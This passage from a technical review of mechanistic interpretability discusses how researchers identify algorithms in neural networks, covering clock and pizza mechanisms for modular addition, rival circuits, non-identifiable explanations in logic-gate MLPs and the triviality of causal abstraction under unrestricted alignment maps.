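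These results cover a minority of the networks, though. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers had circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left their mechanisms for later study.

### One mechanism at a more abstract level

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clock and pizza are two implementations of one algorithm. They model this algorithm on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to find a number from its remainders. If an answer modulo 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7, it is one of 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it leaves 10 when divided by 13, it is one of 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists, which are called cosets.

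Because 59 is prime, there are no useful exact cosets, but a neuron can approximate one. At frequency 17, adding 7 to the input moves it around the circle 17 × 7/59 = 2 + 1/59 times, so it ends up close to where it started. A neuron that responds to 0 therefore responds nearly as strongly to 7, 14, 52 and 45. Neurons at each frequency pick out an approximate coset that contains the answer, and the output layer adds up their contributions.

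A few frequencies are enough. McCracken and colleagues prove that with *m* random frequencies, the right answer leads every other by more than δ*m*, with probability at least ρ, if

$$m>\frac{2\ln p-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}.$$

For *p* = 59, four frequencies give at least a 50% chance of a lead of one tenth of the maximum score. Earlier studies found three to seven frequencies in networks with learned embeddings. The number of frequencies that networks learned also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus in clocks, pizzas and plain MLPs.

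This is good evidence for a shared template, but the template leaves out the factor that separates the two mechanisms, which depends on *a*−*b*. The theorem models the output as a sum of cosines of *w*(*a*+*b*−*c*) without that factor. McCracken and colleagues allow that the low-level circuits can differ, and compare them to versions of one search algorithm that store their data differently.

A follow-up with several of the same authors makes a stronger claim. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, say that the pure clock doesn't arise in practice. Their argument starts from the first MLP layer, where most neurons, before the nonlinearity, have the form

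$$\cos(wa+\varphi)+\cos(wb+\varphi').$$

If the two phases φ and φ′ are equal in every neuron, all the neurons of one frequency are weighted sums of two numbers, cos *wa* + cos *wb* and sin *wa* + sin *wb*, which are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint. If the phases are unrelated, the neurons are weighted sums of four numbers, the separate coordinates of *a* and *b*. The clock's cos *w*(*a*+*b*) does not appear in either case.

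They checked this on two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one of each kind. In the groups of neurons they examined, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points filled a disc in the clock network as well as the pizza network. Only an MLP that received the two embeddings side by side, rather than added together, used all four numbers.

So the network that supplied the textbook example of the clock also passes through the pizza's disc. But the same paper's appendix reports differences that the phrase "the same algorithm" leaves out. The distance between the distributions of gradient symmetricity is 0.78 for the two kinds of transformer and 1.35 for the two MLP designs at the extremes. Some neurons in networks with learned attention also carry a term in *w*(*a*+*b*), which requires multiplication. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe attention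 here as a weak nonlinearity. The evidence fits a common first stage with a varying amount of multiplication better than either two separate algorithms or a single identical one.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a later study of modular multiplication, cites both readings. It credits Zhong and colleagues with showing that one task has several solutions, and McCracken and colleagues with unifying those solutions.

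### Group multiplication, where the accounts differed more than the networks

Modular addition is a special case of multiplication in a group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. Another group, S₅, consists of the 120 ways to reorder five objects. A network trained on S₅ receives two reorderings and has to output the one that results from doing both.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that such networks represent each element *x* as a matrix ρ(*x*), multiply the matrices, and score each candidate *z* by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(*x*)ρ(*y*)ρ(*z*)⁻¹. The trace is largest when *z* is the product of *x* and *y*. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, the trace is 2 cos *w*(*a*+*b*−*c*), and the method reduces to the clock algorithm.

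Stander and colleagues, in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), studied the same task and architecture but explained the network differently. They found neurons that respond to cosets, such as the set of all reorderings that move the second object to fourth place, and concluded that the network computes the product by combining this information.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024; a different team from the one that replied to Makelov and colleagues) found that both descriptions hold for individual neurons, but neither explains how the neurons work together. In the circuits it describes, the matrices permute a small set of vectors, such as five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. A neuron's input weights have this structure exactly when they fit both earlier descriptions. So the dispute was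 about incomplete descriptions of one kind of network, and gave no evidence of two mechanisms.

Unlike the matrix account, the new account also explains why networks learn one of the two four-dimensional matrix representations of S₅ much more often than the other. The smallest set of vectors that the matrices permute has 5 members for the common representation and 10 for the rare one. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors, so the common representation takes 25 neurons and the rare one takes 100.

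Wu, Jaburi and colleagues tested the accounts by turning them into proofs about accuracy. A program uses the explanation to build an idealised network and calculates the margin by which the correct answer outscores the others. It then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the margin exceeds that bound, the real network must be right. If the explanation captures the network's structure, the program can do this faster than by trying every input.

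| Method, on 100 networks trained on S₅ | Mean accuracy guaranteed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Coset account | 0% | – |
| Shuffled-vector account | 50.4% | 0.75 s |

The 50.4% is an average over two groups. For 45 of the networks the shuffled-vector account guaranteed at least 95%, and for about half it gave no guarantee. Many of the failures had identifiable causes. In some networks, a vector that should be the same throughout a circuit varied from neuron to neuron, and these networks also had a higher loss and larger weights. In others, some pairs of vectors had no neuron. All 100 networks fitted both earlier descriptions, so the differences between the networks appear only in a more detailed account.

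A guarantee of 0% is weak evidence against an account, because the program calculates it using the worst case for everything the account doesn't specify. The interventions that Stander and colleagues offered in support of cosets were also weak evidence, because when Wu, Jaburi and colleagues ran them on a network for which the coset account couldn't be true, the results still favored that account.

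### When two mechanisms count as the same

All these disputes depend on how much two networks may differ and still share a mechanism. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) define an interpretation as a causal model that abstracts a network, and its implementations as all the networks it abstracts. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. They are approximately equivalent if every implementation of each lies less than a chosen distance ε from the other's set of implementations.

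By this definition the clock and pizza formulas are not equivalent, since a network whose scores shrink with *a*−*b* implements only the pizza formula. But networks of both kinds implement the template of approximate cosets. Whether two networks share a mechanism therefore depends on the level of detail. Sun and Toneva accept this, and argue that a definition without a fixed level of abstraction leads to pathological results. The answer also depends on which alignment maps one allows, because without restrictions the set of implementations can grow to include every network with the right outputs.

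The method estimates equivalence by sampling, because nobody can list all the implementations of an interpretation. It starts with two networks and makes variants of each by changing components that have no effect on the task. It then tests whether a network's hidden activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Closeness is how well a linear map turns one set of activations into the other, which discounts differences of basis. The score, called congruity, is 1 if the variant is closer only about half the time, as expected when the networks share an interpretation, and 0 if the variant is always closer.

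To calibrate the method, they wrote six programs that decide whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, four by sorting and two by counting. They compiled the programs into transformers and made 100 variants of each, so they knew which networks ran the same program. Congruity was high between those networks. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so it also reflects broad similarity between programs.

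On indirect object identification, the task with Mary and John, earlier studies had found different circuits in GPT-2 models and in the Pythia family of language models. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. These scores agree with the earlier findings, but the families also differ in training data and architecture, which could lower the score between them even if they use the same algorithm. Two Pythia models scored unexpectedly high against a GPT-2 model, and Sun and Toneva have no firm explanation.

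### Months and weekdays in Llama

Large language models also do modular addition, for instance to answer "what month is six months after August?". *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers, gets 14, and only later converts 14 to February. It does not use a clock with period 12, as one might expect from earlier findings that language models represent months and weekdays on circles.

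They used DAS to find where the model combines its inputs. Swapping either the month or the number of months to add just before the MLP in layer 18 gave an IIA above 95%. After that MLP, the IIA for the input month fell by about 80 points, and the IIA for the answer rose to 100%. The same happened for weekdays, hours and plain addition, although they trained DAS separately on each task. At the position where the model gives its answer, they could reliably recover the circle of months only from about layer 22 onward, after the model had computed the sum.

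The decisive experiment patched activations from questions about months into prompts such as "3+5=". Sums of 9 and 21 both lead to September, so they share a point on a circle with period 12, but they sit at 324 and 36 degrees on a circle with period 10. After the patch, Llama gave different numbers for questions with these two sums. Overall it gave the expected sum in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were too high by exactly 100. Even when Llama had answered the month question incorrectly, as with twenty months after October, the patch produced the correct sum 63% of the time. In the other direction, patching from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to produce February.

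Feucht and colleagues also trained probes on plain addition and found circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Moving activations along these circles changed the answers about months, weekdays and hours as predicted, but only when the inserted signal was ten times its normal size. They suggest that the circles alone may therefore not fully override the rest of the computation. They traced the addition to 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2% of its neurons. These 28 neurons fall into groups that each handle one period.

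Llama differs from the small transformers in a way that the coset template doesn't cover, since it computes the full sum before reducing it to a month. But the small networks were trained only on sums modulo *p*, whereas Llama had learned ordinary addition and couldn't compute sums modulo 7, 12 or 24 when Feucht and colleagues prompted it for them directly.

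## How many explanations pass when all of them can be counted?

If a network has only a few neurons and its task has only four possible inputs, one can list and test every candidate explanation of a given kind. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with small multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) that had learned logic gates. They found that the usual tests almost never narrow the candidates to one. When more than one passes, they call the explanations non-identifiable, a term from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data allow only one value for each of its parameters.

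### Circuit first or algorithm first

For Méloux and colleagues, an explanation consists of an algorithm and its location in the network, and researchers can start from either end.

A circuit-first search starts by finding a circuit, a subset of the network's neurons and connections that gives the network's answers when run alone. The criterion is circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network disagree. The next step is to interpret the circuit neuron by neuron. For logic gates, this means choosing for each neuron a cutoff above which its activation counts as 1, and a gate that computes this reading from the readings of the neurons before it. An interpretation passes if the gates' outputs match the readings on every input.

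In an algorithm-first search, researchers write down an algorithm and then look for neurons that behave like its variables. A match counts if its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 1. Distributed alignment search (DAS) works in this order.

There are therefore four things that might not be unique: the circuit, its interpretation, the algorithm, and the algorithm's location.

### 85 circuits for XOR

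XOR is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Méloux and colleagues trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute it. The network has 18 connections, which gives 262,144 possible sets of connections. They found 85 circuits with zero error. These circuits had 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each.

For the algorithm-first search on this network, they tested just two formulas:

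$$(A\ \text{NAND}\ B)\ \text{AND}\ (A\ \text{OR}\ B)$$
$$(\neg A\ \text{AND}\ B)\ \text{OR}\ (A\ \text{AND}\ \neg B)$$

NAND is 0 only when both inputs are 1, and ¬ means "not". We call these the NAND formula and the two-case formula. They give the same answers but use different intermediate variables.

| *A*, *B* | *A* NAND *B* | *A* OR *B* | ¬*A* AND *B* | *A* AND ¬*B* | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
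| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The variables of the NAND formula have the same values on (0, 1) and (1, 0), but those of the two-case formula differ between these inputs. So the formulas are different algorithms, not one algorithm with its variables renamed. None of the four things is unique in this network, where both formulas reached an IIA of 1 and together have 159 perfect minimal mappings (perfect mappings not contained in a larger one).

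### How both formulas can fit one network

A hand-built network, constructed here and not taken from the paper, shows one way this can happen. Its first layer computes

$$p=\text{ReLU}(B-A),\quad q=\text{ReLU}(A-B),\quad r=\text{ReLU}(A+B-1),$$

and its second layer computes

$$s=\text{ReLU}(p+q+r),\quad t=\text{ReLU}(1-r).$$

The output is *y* = *s* + *t* − 1, which counts as 1 if it exceeds 0.5. On the four inputs, *p* and *q* are the variables of the two-case formula, *s* is *A* OR *B*, and *t* is *A* NAND *B*.

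With (0, 0) as the base and (0, 1) as the source, copying *p* from the source makes *s* and *t* both 1, so the output is 1, as the two-case formula predicts. Copying *s* instead also gives 1, as the NAND formula predicts. Every other swap also gives the predicted output, even if we take a formula's two variables from different sources, because *r* cancels and *y* always equals *p* + *q* unless we intervene on the second layer.

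The two formulas don't conflict in this network. The first layer separates the two cases and the second regroups them, so a longer algorithm could include both formulas. Méloux and colleagues would still count them as incompatible. They define two explanations as incompatible if both explain the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification but give different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Some of the explanations they count as incompatible may therefore be partial descriptions of one longer algorithm.

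Others are harder to reconcile, like *v* and *e*₃ in the copying network, which each pass when patched alone but fail when patched together. IIA as Méloux and colleagues define it swaps one variable at a time, so it wouldn't detect such a failure.

### What the counts include and leave out

An appendix covers another XOR network of the same size, which has 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations. It lists all 24 interpretations of one of these circuits, which show how the counts get so large.

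One source of multiple explanations is the choice of cutoff. With a cutoff of −0.003, the first neuron of this circuit computes NAND, and with a cutoff of 0.321 it computes NOR, which is 1 only when both inputs are 0. Its activation must be lowest when both inputs are 1, higher when one is, and highest when neither is. A variable with two values can't record all three levels, so the cutoff has to group the middle level with either the highest or the lowest.

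The other source is combinations of values that never occur. Let *f* and *g* be the two neurons in the second hidden layer. In the first two interpretations on the list, *f* is 0 exactly when XOR is 1, and *g* is *A* NAND *B*. One interpretation computes the output as NOT *f*, the other as *g* AND NOT *f*. They differ only when *f* and *g* are both 0, which no input produces but an interchange intervention can. If we copy *g* from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1), the predicted output is 1 under NOT *f* and 0 under *g* AND NOT *f*. The circuit-first search never runs this test because its criterion concerns only ordinary runs. If we compare only the readings that each neuron gets on the four inputs, the 24 interpretations reduce to six.

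The algorithm-first counts contain duplicates too. Of the 56 XOR formulas that Méloux and colleagues considered possible at this depth, four fit the appendix network, with 12 mappings in all. But two of the four are

$$\neg(A\wedge B)\wedge(A\vee B)\quad\text{and}\quad\neg\big((A\wedge B)\vee\neg(A\vee B)\big),$$

which use the same neurons with 0 and 1 exchanged. (∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or".) The other two formulas form a similar pair, which computes XOR and then redundantly combines it with *A* OR *B*. Without the relabelling, there are two algorithms and six mappings. The paper says its enumeration leaves out trivial variations such as negated gates, but this list contains them. In this network, the evidence for rival algorithms is therefore weak. The evidence for rival locations is better, since two different first-layer neurons can each stand for *A* OR *B*.

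The circuit count isn't restricted to minimal circuits either, so a working circuit can count again with an extra connection that makes no difference.

Other choices make the counts too low. The interpretation search assigns each gate to a single neuron, although several neurons could share a gate. In the experiments on larger networks, Méloux and colleagues searched only for circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network's components, because the full search would have taken too long. They also considered only two-valued variables and searched sets of neurons rather than rotated directions. In the copying network, a search limited to sets of neurons would find only one of the passing directions.

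### Larger networks, more tasks and better training

Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on many networks with two to five neurons in each hidden layer. The medians below exclude networks in which they found no valid explanation.

| Search | Median with 2 neurons per layer | Median with 5 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first (interpretations) | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithm first (minimal mappings) | 8 | 3,700 |

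Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The number of explanations grows partly because the number of candidate sets of connections rises from about a thousand to about a trillion.

Training one network on several gates at once had the opposite effect. With three neurons per hidden layer, the number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose from one to four, but did not change significantly from four to six. Méloux and colleagues had expected a network trained on more tasks to use its activations more efficiently. Language models learn a vast number of tasks, so counts from single-gate networks may overstate how many explanations fit a larger model.

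A network that computes its gate only approximately might allow more explanations than one that computes it exactly. A test of this used networks trained until their loss fell below cutoffs between 0.1 and 0.000001. Cutoffs of 0.00001 or lower gave modestly fewer algorithms, but the number of mappings per algorithm didn't change. The number of circuits was lower at the 0.1 cutoff and stayed level across the others. Even some untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had several explanations.

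Random noise in the training inputs changed the circuit-first results but hardly affected the others.

| Average per network | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | 52.3 | 28.6 |
| Interpretations per circuit | 2,270 | 16,400 |
| Algorithms | 2.70 | 2.56 |
| Minimal mappings | 9.86 | 9.89 |

If the 2.70 algorithms include relabelled pairs like those in the appendix, many of these networks may have only one or two distinct algorithms.

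They also trained a larger MLP to tell handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST images. Its layers have 784, 128, 128, 3, 3, 3 and 1 neurons. They searched only the last four layers, using the activations these receive from the rest of the network, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Each is also a valid circuit for the whole network when joined to the unpruned first part, so the whole network has at least as many. But these circuits differ only in the last few neurons, so we learn little from them about how the network processes the image.

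### Four algorithms for one task in Alpaca

Nobody can list every algorithm that a large language model might use, so researchers compare the ones they think of. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) compares four possible algorithms for Alpaca, an instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters. Each prompt contains an amount and an instruction to say yes only if the item costs between two prices, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars. Alpaca answers correctly 85% of the time.

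The experiments used Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that also learns how many coordinates each variable needs. The table gives each algorithm's best IIA across all the layers and positions searched, next to the approximate score with a random rotation.

| Algorithm | Variable | Random rotation | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the amount is above the lower bound | 0.50 | 0.90 |
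| Left and right boundary | That check and the one for the upper bound | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Bracket identity | The two bounds together | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Mid-point distance | The mid-point between the bounds | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The IIA can exceed the model's accuracy because a swap sometimes corrects an answer that Alpaca would otherwise get wrong. The two best algorithms are compatible, since the left-boundary algorithm is the other algorithm with one variable left out.

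Unlike the XOR result, this test ranked the candidates clearly. But Wu and colleagues searched only from the amount to the end of the prompt, plus the token just before the amount as a control. The bounds come earlier, and the two low-scoring algorithms have variables that depend only on the bounds. Alpaca could store such a variable before it reaches the amount and use it later. The comparison therefore shows that boundary checks fit best at the positions searched, but it doesn't rule out a bracket or mid-point variable earlier in the prompt.

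They also checked that the boundary alignments weren't artefacts of the search. A rotation learned with the bounds 5.49 and 8.49 reached an IIA of 0.94 on those bounds and 0.95 on the bounds 2.51 and 5.51. Other rotations still scored 0.83 when irrelevant sentences came before the prompt or when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False". In an untrained model of the same design, Boundless DAS found alignments with an IIA of up to 0.69, but they fell to 0 on these checks.

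The checks are good evidence that Alpaca computes something close to the boundary comparisons. But they compare each alignment with chance, not with a rival algorithm that fits equally well. Wu and colleagues say that even with an IIA of 100%, the structure identified would be correct but "perhaps not the only correct abstraction".

### Rival circuits in language models

Several later studies looked in pretrained language models for the multiplicity that Méloux and colleagues had found. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that solve the task with Mary and John when every other connection is set to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share only 96, but both choose the right name every time. Across twenty such searches, 7,382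 connections appeared in at least one circuit and only 11 appeared in every circuit.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the circuits don't converge on a common core, but their other results make this less clear. The 11 shared connections alone reach over 90% accuracy, and a path of three connections reaches 86.7%. Removing the first circuit from the model lowers its accuracy to 46%, about chance, even though 93% of the second circuit's connections remain. Either the second circuit depends heavily on the 96 connections it shares with the first, or a circuit that works alone can fail when the model's other connections are active.

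They also searched for circuits without the three-connection path. These averaged only 52.3% on the whole task, but when they treated the two orders of the names as separate tasks, they found sparse circuits that performed well. In the full model, removing any one connection in the path leaves accuracy above 99%, while removing any two lowers it to about 31%.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, argue that different circuits can implement the same mechanism. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models using a task where the model continues a repeated sequence, such as predicting "D" after "A B C D … A B C". Some circuits came from inputs with common tokens and others from inputs with rare ones, and their connections differed. But connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In the four models above 70 million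 parameters, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping activations between the groups showed no difference in what they represent.

To check whether these tests would miss a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow two rules that use different components, and the tests detected the difference. The researchers suggest that many connections are redundant and that small differences in the inputs decide which ones the search keeps. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, reports that its rival circuits were not functionally interchangeable. The number of connections two circuits share is therefore a poor guide to whether they do the same thing.

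In a language model, counting every explanation is possible if one first narrows the search to a few neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used two-step questions. In one about *The Lion King*, the first step gives the main character, Simba, and the second gives the answer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This usually made the model prefer the first step's answer (Simba) to the final answer (Scar). Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons.

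| Model | Questions whose answer all 12 neurons changed | Of these, with two non-overlapping subsets that each changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

Such pairs were more common when the right answer had a smaller lead. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions where it led by less than 4 logits, but for only 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz calls this comparison exploratory because the cutoff was chosen after some of the results had been seen. The pattern is expected if the neurons' effects roughly add up, as they did here, because two separate subsets are more likely to each overcome a small lead than a large one.

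However, the neurons may not all carry "Simba". Activations from an unrelated two-step question also reduced the lead substantially, so part of the effect comes from disrupting the right answer. Finding two subsets that each change the answer is therefore weaker evidence that the same variable has two locations.

### Does it matter if there are several?

Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic view that an explanation only needs to be useful for predicting or controlling the network, so having several is no problem if they all work. They apply this view to the dispute over interpretability illusions, where the developers of DAS replied that their directions still predict and control the model's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues think that stating the purpose of an explanation resolves the dispute.

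This helps only if one also specifies the kind of control. In the copying network, *v* is useful for steering, but deleting the two units it combines does not change the output.

Philosophers of science who accept several explanations of one phenomenon often point out that the explanations serve different purposes or work at different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues excluded such cases by fixing both the purpose and the kind of simplification. They also ask whether a unique explanation is achievable at all, and compare rival explanations to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which use different basic quantities but predict the same result for every experiment. The comparison fits some of the XOR explanations badly. For example, (NOT *f*) and (*g* AND NOT *f*) agree on every input, and both pass because nobody ran the experiment that would tell them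 apart, a single swap of *g*.

To arrive at a single explanation, Méloux and colleagues discuss using stricter causal criteria or choosing the simplest candidate. They doubt that one extra neuron justifies rejecting a completely different explanation, and in their experiments sparsity didn't narrow the candidates to one. The NAND formula and the two-case formula both use three gates if negations aren't counted. In GPT-2, the simplicity rule would favour the three-connection path over the circuits with more than a thousand connections, although the path gets about one prompt in eight wrong and the larger circuits get them all right.

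## How much freedom may the map between algorithm and network have?

How many explanations pass depends on which alignment maps we allow. Méloux and colleagues allowed only sets of whole neurons, DAS allows rotations, and the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible function. Sutter and colleagues prove that allowing any invertible function gives too much freedom, because under five assumptions every algorithm for a task can then be mapped onto every network that solves the task.

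### Hiding the algorithm in the map

The assumptions are:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for texts and digital images.
2. In every layer, different inputs produce different activations, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that produces it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables, in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
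5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights if we ignore rounding. The third can fail, since some output layers can never rank certain words first, but in practice language models seem able to produce every word. As in DAS, the theorem covers only interventions that insert values from actual runs.

A small example constructed for this report shows why these assumptions are enough. A network receives two inputs, *A* and *B*, each 0 or 1, and must return *A*. Its hidden layer holds (*A*, *B*), and it answers 1 if the first coordinate is above 0.5. The algorithm stores *B* in a variable *V* and returns *A* XOR *B* XOR *V*. Normally *V* equals *B*, so the two cancel and the algorithm returns *A*. If an intervention changes *V*, the algorithm's answer flips. This is a bad description of the network, because the network's answer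 never depends on *B*.

No linear map makes the algorithm fit. Copying *V* from (0, 1) into (0, 0) would have to raise the first coordinate from 0 to above 0.5, and copying it from (1, 1) into (1, 0) would have to lower it from 1 to 0.5 or less. A linear patch can't do both, because source and base differ by (0, 1) in each case and the patch therefore adds the same vector to both activations.

A nonlinear map can succeed by giving each activation two new coordinates. The first, *B*, stands for *V*, and the second, 2*A* + *B*, is different for each input.

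| Input (*A*, *B*) | New coordinates | With *V* changed | Algorithm's answer | Activation we assign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 2) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 3) |
| (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 2) | 0 | (0, 2) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 3) | (0, 3) | 0 | (0, 3) |

No input produces the coordinates in the third column, so we can choose which activations they stand for. We pick unused activations that make the network output the algorithm's answer. Some invertible function of the plane maps all eight pairs of coordinates to their activations, and with that function the algorithm has an IIA of 1.

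The same construction works for larger networks. Because the inputs are countable and have distinct activations, some activations are always unused, and the third assumption guarantees one for each answer we need. The fifth assumption covers swaps that leave the variable unchanged. But the table of answers is in the map, not in the network. Sutter and colleagues say their proof needs perfect information about the hidden states and the network, and call this a form of "extreme overfitting".

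### Alignments in networks that can't do the task

The theorem doesn't establish whether gradient descent can find such maps. To test this, Sutter and colleagues compared whole-neuron maps and rotations with a reversible network, or RevNet. A RevNet splits a vector into two halves and repeatedly adds a learned function of one half to the other. Subtracting the same terms in reverse order undoes this, so the map is invertible however complicated the learned functions are.

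They first repeated the experiments on hierarchical equality. With rotations, the IIA of the pairwise algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, but with a ten-layer RevNet it was close to perfect in all three layers. So the earlier finding that the equality relations are present in the first layer but not in later ones depends partly on using rotations as the map. In networks with random weights, the most complex RevNet still reached an IIA above 80%.

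The algorithm that stores the first object stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Other experiments suggest that the layers do retain the object's identity, so a map may exist but be hard to find. Sutter and colleagues therefore think the RevNet was too small.

The second task was indirect object identification, the one with Mary and John. The algorithm's variable was the order of the names, and the networks were Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest had learned the task, but the RevNet aligned the algorithm with all four models. The alignment was perfect in every model when the weights were random. After training, it was less accurate in the two smallest, perhaps because their activations had become concentrated in a few directions.

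These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. Copying a variable from an input into the same input changes nothing, so a network that gets the answer wrong still gets it wrong. The perfect scores must come from swaps between different inputs, where the map can do the computation that the network doesn't.

Sutter and colleagues also followed the largest model through training. It began to solve the task around step 3,000, but an eight-layer RevNet had a nearly perfect IIA at every step, including the first. RevNets with one or two layers reached a perfect IIA only later in training. The IIA of rotations roughly followed the model's accuracy, though it sometimes exceeded it. Sutter and colleagues find it tempting to conclude that the model represents the variable linearly, but say they can't justify this formally.

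In these tests, the maps worked on sentences that weren't in the training data, but the IIA was low when those sentences also contained new names. Testing with new names therefore reveals a problem with these maps, although it didn't reveal one with the MLP direction that Makelov and colleagues consider illusory.

Banning nonlinear maps would exclude the nonlinear representations that some networks use. Geiger and colleagues, in their paper on computational explanation, mention small recurrent networks that repeat a sequence of symbols and store each symbol's identity as a direction and its position as a magnitude. They know of no variable that a pretrained large language model stores nonlinearly, although some features need more than one dimension. Sutter and colleagues call the choice between linear and nonlinear maps a dilemma because linear maps may miss real variables and nonlinear maps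 have no principled limit on their complexity.

A similar dispute arose over probes, because a powerful probe may memorise a property instead of finding where the network represents it. Researchers proposed several remedies, such as measuring how much a probe can memorise or penalising its complexity, but Sutter and colleagues say the debate was never settled.

### An old argument about computation

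Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem to arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that physical systems implement computations far too easily. Suppose a system implements a computation whenever we can match its successive states to the computation's. A rock in the sun passes through four temperatures while a simple machine alternates between states A and B. If we label the first and third temperatures A and the second and fourth B, the rock counts as carrying out the machine's computation, but only because we chose labels that make the states match.

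David Chalmers replied that a physical system implements a computation only if it has a part for each of the several components of the computational state, and the causal relations among those parts match the computation's rules. The rock doesn't meet these conditions because its four temperatures don't determine what would have happened if it had started in B.

The network that returns *A* passes this kind of causal test because it responds correctly to every change of *V*, but it has no separate physical part for *V*. The alignment map supplies one by describing the layer in new coordinates and then dividing those coordinates into parts. Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than the older ones because adding causal requirements doesn't block it.

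### Implementation without explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep the permissive definition. They think that a causal account should give us control over the system and correct answers about what would happen if a variable were different, and that any alignment map does this. They compare the theorem to results showing that any system that behaves successfully in a certain way must have some corresponding internal structure. Those results also place no limit on the mapping.

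One of their examples shows how much this allows. A program for hierarchical equality stores `same_left` but, like the counting program, never uses it. It computes the whole answer separately in one step and returns that answer. We can then define a new variable, `same_right`, that is True when `same_left` and the answer agree. On (A, A, B, C), `same_left` is True and the answer is False, so `same_right` is False, which is correct because the second pair doesn't match.

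If we set `same_left` to False and hold the new variable fixed, the answer must become True, as in the pairwise program. Overwriting `same_left` in the original program has no effect. To set it in the new description, we also have to replace the rule that computes the answer with one that checks whether the second pair differs. Under the permissive definition, the original program implements the pairwise algorithm even though it does not use one of that algorithm's two variables.

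Geiger and colleagues recognise that many people would deny this. They think this intuition is about what makes a good explanation, not what counts as implementation. We usually want to know what a system will do on inputs we haven't tried, after more training, or on a task we can describe only loosely. Suppose a child sees two shapes and two faces, and correctly judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or both don't. If the child uses the pairwise algorithm, we can expect the child to succeed when up and down arrows replace the faces, because only the objects have changed. If the map doesn't reflect how the system works, we have no reason to expect this. For instance, the table for the network that returns *A* covers only four inputs, so we can't use it to predict the output for a fifth.

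They also have some evidence that simpler maps help here. Huang and colleagues found that variables located with linear maps helped predict how well a model would do on variants of a task. One variant was the price comparison that Alpaca solved, but with prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

On this answer, "the network implements the algorithm" is a weak claim, and any further requirements apply to "the algorithm explains the network". The answer doesn't specify which maps are explanatory, and Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to differ between kinds of systems and tasks. In practice their position is close to that of Sutter and colleagues, who recommend deciding case by case and also treat generalisation as essential. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, defends the field more generally by arguing that sceptics should assess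 it claim by claim, and calls for firmer theoretical foundations.

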